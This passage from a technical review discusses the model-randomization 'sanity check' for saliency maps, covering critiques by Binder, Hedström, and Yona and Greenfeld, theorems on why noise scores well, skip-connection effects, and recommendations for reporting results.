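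Two networks can have different path distributions but similar saliency maps, because many paths end at the same pixel. Suppose half of the trained network's paths go through unit A to pixel 1 and half go through unit B to pixel 2. The random network's paths go through units C and D instead, but half still end at each pixel. The Hellinger distance between the two path distributions is 1, but both maps give the pixels equal scores.

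This helps locate the problem, but it does not fix the map. The user sees only the total for each pixel, and the paper accepts that a map failing the ordinary test is still unsuitable for debugging.

The Hellinger distance and the similarity of the maps were also almost uncorrelated across the 565 photographs, with no correlation stronger than 0.19. The photographs whose gradient maps changed most were often not those whose relevance-propagation maps changed most, so a single photograph is a poor basis for comparing methods.

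### How later papers retell the verdicts

Recent papers often summarize *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* in one sentence that names no methods. Angelakis writes that "visually plausible maps can persist after model randomization", which remains accurate after the correction to the guided backpropagation result. Saini and Manikandan write that some methods produce "nearly identical maps for trained and randomly initialized networks". This matches the original text but overstates the similarity in the corrected guided backpropagation result, where the fully random network gives a noisier map. Neither sentence mentions the correction, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* does.

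*Playing the Network Backward* describes its map comparison as reproducing the results of Adebayo and colleagues and of Sixt and colleagues. The comparison reproduces the general finding that some maps keep part of their structure in a random network, and it supports the original verdicts that gradients and Grad-CAM pass. But its clearest examples of surviving structure come from relevance propagation, LIME and KernelSHAP, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test, and it provides no new evidence that the guided methods fail.

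SmoothGrad received no explicit verdict in 2018, so its partial failure on MobileNetV2 neither confirms nor contradicts one. Anyone reporting that it passed should cite the newer results for fully random networks and mention that the maps barely changed when only the top layer was random.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test deconvolution (called DeconvNet earlier), so it doesn't belong on a list of methods that failed in 2018 either. It may appear on such lists because Nie and colleagues analysed it alongside guided backpropagation. The study to cite is Zimmermann and Loho's, which provides direct evidence that deconvolution maps hardly depend on the top layers of VGG-16. They kept the trained convolutional layers, so their result doesn't show what would happen in a fully random network.

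## What can be concluded from a pass or a fail?

A pass shows that a method's saliency maps depend on the randomized weights. It doesn't show that the maps are correct, and even maps of pure noise can pass. A fail is a good reason not to use the method for a task that depends on those weights, but only if randomizing them should have changed the map. Sometimes the map shouldn't change, because the network still responds to the image in much the same way, or because the trained and random networks both respond to the same pixels.

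### Why noise scores so well

Binder and colleagues proved that a useless map can get an almost ideal similarity score. Their Theorem 1 considers one patch of an image and the two maps of it, *A* from the trained network and *B* from the randomized one. It treats the scores as random variables with fixed means and a covariance of at least zero. Among all such pairs of maps, those with zero covariance have the lowest expected SSIM in absolute value, and for them

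$$|\text{SSIM}| \le \frac{k}{\operatorname{var}(A) + \operatorname{var}(B) + k}$$

The proof has two steps. The first factor of SSIM, which compares the means, can't exceed 1 in size, because 2|*ab*| ≤ *a*² + *b*². The second factor is smallest when the covariance is zero. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is 0.04, as calculated earlier. The theorem excludes negative covariances, which can bring SSIM even closer to zero, and noise would still score very low.

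Other measures have the same weakness. Unrelated maps have an expected Spearman correlation of 0, and only negatively related maps have a lower one. Binder and colleagues also considered the mean squared difference between maps, which is higher when the maps change more. If both maps have a mean of 0 and a root mean square of 1, the expected value is 2 for unrelated maps and less for positively related ones. In their experiments, gradients and integrated gradients scored close to 2.

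A simple model shows how much noise can matter. Suppose both maps contain exactly the same pattern *p*, which doesn't depend on the weights at all, plus independent noise *n*. The correlation between the maps is

$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(p)}{\operatorname{var}(p) + \operatorname{var}(n)}$$

If the noise has the same variance as the pattern, the correlation is 0.5. If the noise has nine times the variance, the correlation is 0.1, which looks like a clear pass even though the pattern never changed.

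Computing the gradient twice on the same network gives the same map, so the map's apparent noise comes from the weights. If randomizing the weights changes the map, the map depends on them. But the size of the change depends on both how noisy the maps are and how much information they contain about the trained network. Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity scores can't separate these two effects, so a lower score doesn't show that one method is better than another.

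### Methods that do badly here and well on occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues became suspicious of the scores because they conflicted with the results of occlusion tests, which hide parts of the image and measure how the network reacts. Their version works as follows:

1. Make a blurred copy of the image.
2. Find the 30 square regions with the highest average scores in the saliency map. The squares are 8 or 15 pixels wide.
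3. Replace these regions one after another with the same regions of the blurred copy.
4. Track how far the network's probability for the class falls.

If the map marks the parts the network relies on, the probability should fall quickly. Binder and colleagues ran this test and top-down randomization on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, and averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet images.

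The two tests ranked the methods very differently. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did worse than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients on the randomization test, because their maps changed less. On the occlusion test, they did substantially better than those three methods.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation maps can locate regions that matter to a trained network, but weaker evidence that they explain the network's choice of class. Blurring hardly affects a patch of clear sky but removes most of the detail from a patch of feathers, so this occlusion test favours methods that highlight edges and texture. An edge detector might also do well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

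Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect standard, because a partly blurred image is unlike the training images and different ways of hiding a region give different results. They still see an advantage in testing the trained network that people will use, rather than a randomized one that nobody would deploy.

### Pixels that the lower layers ignore

A faithful map can also stay similar after randomization when the lower layers keep their trained weights. As explained for Grad-CAM, any pixel that doesn't affect the output of those layers should get a score of zero both before and after randomization. These shared zeros make the two maps more similar, as the black pixels in MNIST did.

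Binder and colleagues kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomized the layers above, using five draws of random weights and photographs of a tench (a fish), a golf ball and a church. The similarity between the maps before and after randomization extended beyond the ignored areas. The outline of the fish, the fingers holding it, the ball and the flagstick all kept clearly positive or negative scores. The researchers then left out the upper layers and applied LRP to the sum of the activations at layer 12. The lake and the grass already had low scores there, so the trained lower layers were largely responsible for the low scores in those areas.

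They infer that beyond this point, a method can only improve its randomization score by becoming less faithful, for example by adding noise. This strictly follows only for pixels that have no influence on the lower layers. The inference also doesn't apply to a fully random network, which has no trained lower layers to preserve the pattern.

### Strong activations tend to stay influential

Theorem 2 by Binder and colleagues concerns the parts of the image to which the lower layers do respond. The theorem assumes that a unit in the first random layer receives *n*ₗ strong activations and *n*ₛ weak ones from the trained layers, and that each strong activation is at least *K* times as large as any weak one. It also assumes that the unit's weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero.

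Each group's total contribution is then also normal with mean zero, but the strong group's total typically has a larger size. If that total is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most

$$P = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

Suppose the groups are equally large and *K* is 5. The arctangent of 5 is about 1.373, so

$$P = 0.5 - \frac{1.373}{3.142} \approx 0.063$$

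The weak activations overtake the strong ones in only about 6% of draws. The probability is higher if there are many more weak activations than strong ones:

| Strong activations are larger by a factor of | Equal numbers | 4 times as many weak ones | 25 times as many weak ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Only the size of a contribution matters for absolute maps, so a weak group can also win with a large negative total. This doubles every probability in the table.

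Binder and colleagues checked whether real networks have such uneven activations by measuring all three networks on 1,000 images. They compared the strongest 5% to 15% of activations in each layer with weaker groups of various sizes and found that the weaker groups would rarely overtake the strong ones. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of activations are not positive. With ReLU units these are zeros, which contribute nothing regardless of the weights.

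Binder and colleagues show that an input that contributes more to a unit's positive sum gets at least as large a saliency score as one that contributes less. This holds for gradient × input, Shapley values (which average an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs) and one version of LRP. A region with large activations in the lower layers will therefore usually stay bright in the saliency map.

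This argument covers one unit at a time, and the researchers rely on pictures to extend it to whole networks. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient or guided backpropagation, which pass a value back through each weight without multiplying it by the activation, so a strong activation with a small weight can get a low score. Theorem 2 therefore helps explain why LRP maps stay similar, but guided backpropagation maps stay similar mostly because the method discards negative values, as described earlier.

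### Skip connections in ResNet-34

Some networks' outputs hardly change when one layer is randomized. In a ResNet, for example, each block adds its result to a copy of its input carried by a skip connection. Randomizing a layer inside the block changes the result but not the copy.

Binder and colleagues randomized single layers inside the blocks of ResNet-34 and compared all 1,000 logits before and after for three photographs. The two sets of logits were clearly correlated. For a layer in the last block, the LRP map also stayed largely the same. The part of that map that came through the skip connection was practically unchanged. The part that came through the randomized weights changed a lot, but it was smaller to begin with.

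For example, suppose the skip connection contributes (6, 2) to the scores of two pixels and the weighted path contributes (1, −1). The map is their sum, (7, 1). If randomization reverses the weighted part to (−1, 1), the map becomes (5, 3). The cosine similarity between the two maps is 0.92, even though the part that depends on the randomized layer has changed sign. Any method that adds the contributions correctly gives this result.

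This is consistent with the finding by Hedström and colleagues that ResNet-18's accuracy falls to chance after the first stage of a top-down cascade. Their cascade began with the final layer, which converts features into logits and has no skip connection around it. Randomizing a layer inside a residual block disrupts the network much less, because the skip connection carries the block's input past that layer.

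Binder and colleagues suggest refining the test by comparing the maps only at pixels to which the intact lower layers respond, and by leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. Both changes would make a fail more meaningful, but they would have to be adapted to each architecture. Part of the original test's appeal is that it works on any network.

### When both networks should highlight the same pixels

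A saliency method may give similar maps for a trained network and a fully random one because both maps are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. The trained network uses the digit, and a random network can also respond mainly to the digit because the other pixels are black. A method that highlights the digit for both networks may therefore be right in both cases. ImageNet photographs could have a milder version of this problem, since many of them show one object near the centre.

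Yona and Greenfeld describe the task as a confounder, a common cause that distorts a comparison. It determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. They therefore propose averaging the change in the map over several tasks *t* that the same image could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[E(x; f_t) - E(x; \hat f)\big]\,P(t \mid x)$$

Here *f*ₜ is a network trained on task *t*, and *f̂* is a random network. With a single ordinary task, the formula reduces to comparing the trained network with the fully random one.

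They then built tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere different from a random one:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, its guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network.
- **Digits and shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the addition, both with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network needed.
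- **Pairs of photographs.** They placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair according to the picture from a fixed group of five classes. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 got about 77% right. Its maps highlighted only the relevant picture, while a random ResNet-18 and one without the fine-tuning gave maps that highlighted both.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. The researchers conclude that the 2018 result for guided backpropagation may be partly due to the choice of tasks, and that the test may be "too weak" to distinguish between methods.

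However, their results are hard to compare with those of cascading randomization, because they replaced or retrained whole networks. The lower layers could therefore differ too, and guided backpropagation maps do depend on those layers. A network that only needs to detect the espresso may learn to suppress the baboon well below the top layer. The experiments therefore don't contradict the finding that randomizing only the upper layers hardly changes the maps. They also rely on example maps judged by eye.

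The same method can look insensitive on one task and sensitive on another. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* is consistent with this, since its integrated gradients maps kept the structure of the image but not of the sentence. A fail on centred, single-object images is therefore weaker evidence than a fail on images with several objects when the network needs only one of them.

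### What the original argument claimed

These objections mostly concern what people have inferred from the scores. Adebayo and colleagues claimed only a necessary condition, that a method useful for debugging "ought to be sensitive to model parameters." *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy and reporting checklist for explanation methods, also describes the test as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task.

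Binder and colleagues agree that changing the weights should change the network's predictions and, through them, the explanation. They would keep the similarity score as a yes-or-no check but object to using it to rank methods. Hedström and colleagues attribute a stronger idea to the 2018 paper, that a method is more faithful the faster its similarity score falls, but that paper requires only a substantial difference.

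A reported pass or fail should say which weights were randomized, because the result can depend on it. Guided backpropagation passes if you randomize the whole network and count any change in the saliency map as a pass, but it comes close to failing if you randomize only the upper layers.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* provides some evidence on how well a pass or a fail predicts usefulness. In one experiment, the researchers placed all birds in front of a sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell the animals apart. The network then classified backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to rely on the background. The researchers compared the saliency maps for 190 images with an ideal map that highlights only the background. The structural similarity (SSIM) was 0.62 for gradients, 0.70 for integrated gradients and 0.58 for guided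 backpropagation.

So the method that had failed on the upper layers was only slightly worse than the gradient at finding this cue. But the bamboo background is full of edges, so a method that highlights edges may find it without depending much on what the network learned. The study did not include an edge detector for comparison.

Another experiment in the study shows that a pass guarantees little. The researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and compared maps for the same image from networks trained with its correct and incorrect labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, including gradients, so the maps were of little help in finding mislabelled images.

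The study also notes that random weights matter in practice because a programming error can accidentally re-initialize part of a network. In a test, 54 people acted as quality testers for a dog-breed classifier and saw its predictions with gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients maps. They firmly rejected a network with a random top layer, but almost always because its predictions were wrong and rarely because of the maps. The randomization test is more useful for checking the saliency method than for finding this bug.

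### Averaging out the noise

Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the scoring in two ways. The first is Smooth MPRT, the version mentioned earlier that averages each network's maps over *N* copies of the image with random noise *g*ᵢ:

$$q_l = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i; f),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i; \hat f_l)\right)$$

They tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies of each image. The results changed steeply up to 50 copies and not much after that.

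If noise had been making some methods look better, those methods should get a higher SSIM after smoothing. That happened. With bottom-up randomization, the SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods and barely changed for guided backpropagation and a version of LRP that only passes back positive contributions. The gap between the methods narrowed:

| Largest SSIM difference between methods | Ordinary test | Smooth MPRT |
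|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | about 0.38 | about 0.34 |
| ResNet-18 | about 0.50 | about 0.46 |

This supports the first objection by Binder and colleagues, but only about a tenth of the gap disappeared. Some noise may remain after averaging 50 maps, but the results suggest that most of the difference between the methods has other causes.

Smoothing also changes which method the test evaluates. SmoothGrad is defined as the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, so applying Smooth MPRT to the gradient amounts to applying the ordinary test to SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that this blurs the distinction between a method and its smoothed version. They add that noise may be a real property of a method, in which case removing it misrepresents the maps that users will see.

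### Measuring the rise in entropy

The second repair, Efficient MPRT, uses the relative increase *q* in the entropy of the map's scores, as defined earlier. It uses a fully random network, which avoids the problems with intact lower layers. A noise map no longer gets an ideal score, because its entropy is about the same for both networks and *q* is therefore close to 0.

Hedström and colleagues applied it to ten methods and a random-map control on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet, and on a small network with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing their order in the 2018 paper. No method was consistently best. The random maps ranked lower than in the ordinary test, but LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad each fell slightly below them in some settings.

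The reversal doesn't necessarily vindicate guided backpropagation. As explained earlier, its map should show a fuller picture of the input when the network is fully random. This probably spreads the scores over more bins, which raises the entropy. The method would then get a good *q* because its map had become a noisy copy of the input.

Grad-CAM can have the opposite problem. If its map goes blank after randomization, all the scores fall into one bin and the entropy is 0. *q* is then −1, its lowest possible value, even though the map has changed almost completely.

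Hedström and colleagues assume that a perfectly faithful map of a random network would have the same entropy as pure noise, and no method reached that value. This standard seems too strict, because a random convolutional network still responds to edges, so a faithful map should show some of them.

They also measured how reliable the three versions of the test are. A reliable test should give stable results after small disturbances to the image or the weights, and different results after large ones. They combined both requirements into a reliability score from 0 to 1 and computed it for each version, using four sets of saliency methods on each of the four combinations of network and dataset. One of the new versions scored highest in all 16 cases, but the original beat Efficient MPRT in four cases and Smooth MPRT in another four. The scores ranged only from 0.52 to 0.74, and many of the differences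 were smaller than their standard deviations. Reliability in this sense also doesn't establish that a saliency method that scores well on the test is faithful.

The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so all ten passed the yes-or-no test, but the amount of change depended on the order of randomization. Guided backpropagation maps seemed almost unaffected when randomization started from the top layer but changed much more when it started from the bottom, which fits the corrected results on that method.

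### What to report

A useful report of the test starts with both signed and absolute scores, since the dispute over integrated gradients showed that either alone can be misleading. If a method doesn't produce negative scores, noting that is enough.

The report should also include a control that uses random maps with the same size and smoothness as the real ones. For Grad-CAM, these could be noise drawn on its coarse grid and enlarged the same way. If the method scores no better than the control, its low similarity may be due to noise. An edge detector is a useful control at the other extreme, since randomizing the model's parameters doesn't change its output.

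The scores should come from several draws of the random weights. It is best to report the variation between draws separately from the variation between images, and to plot the whole distribution of scores, as *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* did.

The most neglected item is how much the network's output changed. Accuracy is not enough, since it can already be at chance level after the first stage. A correlation between the logits of all classes before and after randomization is easy to compute and would have revealed the unusual case in ResNet-34. Together with the change in the map, it suggests how to interpret each stage:

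| | Map changes a lot | Map hardly changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Logits change a lot** | The map depends on the randomized weights, but may still be noisy or wrong. | The method may be insensitive to these weights, or both networks may respond to the same pixels. |
| **Logits hardly change** | The map may be noisy, or the network may reach a similar output in a different way. | This is what a faithful method could give, so it doesn't count against the method. |

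People usually call the top right cell a fail. To tell which explanation applies, you can repeat the test on images with two objects after training the network to use only one of them. If the trained network's map highlights both objects equally, the method is probably at fault.
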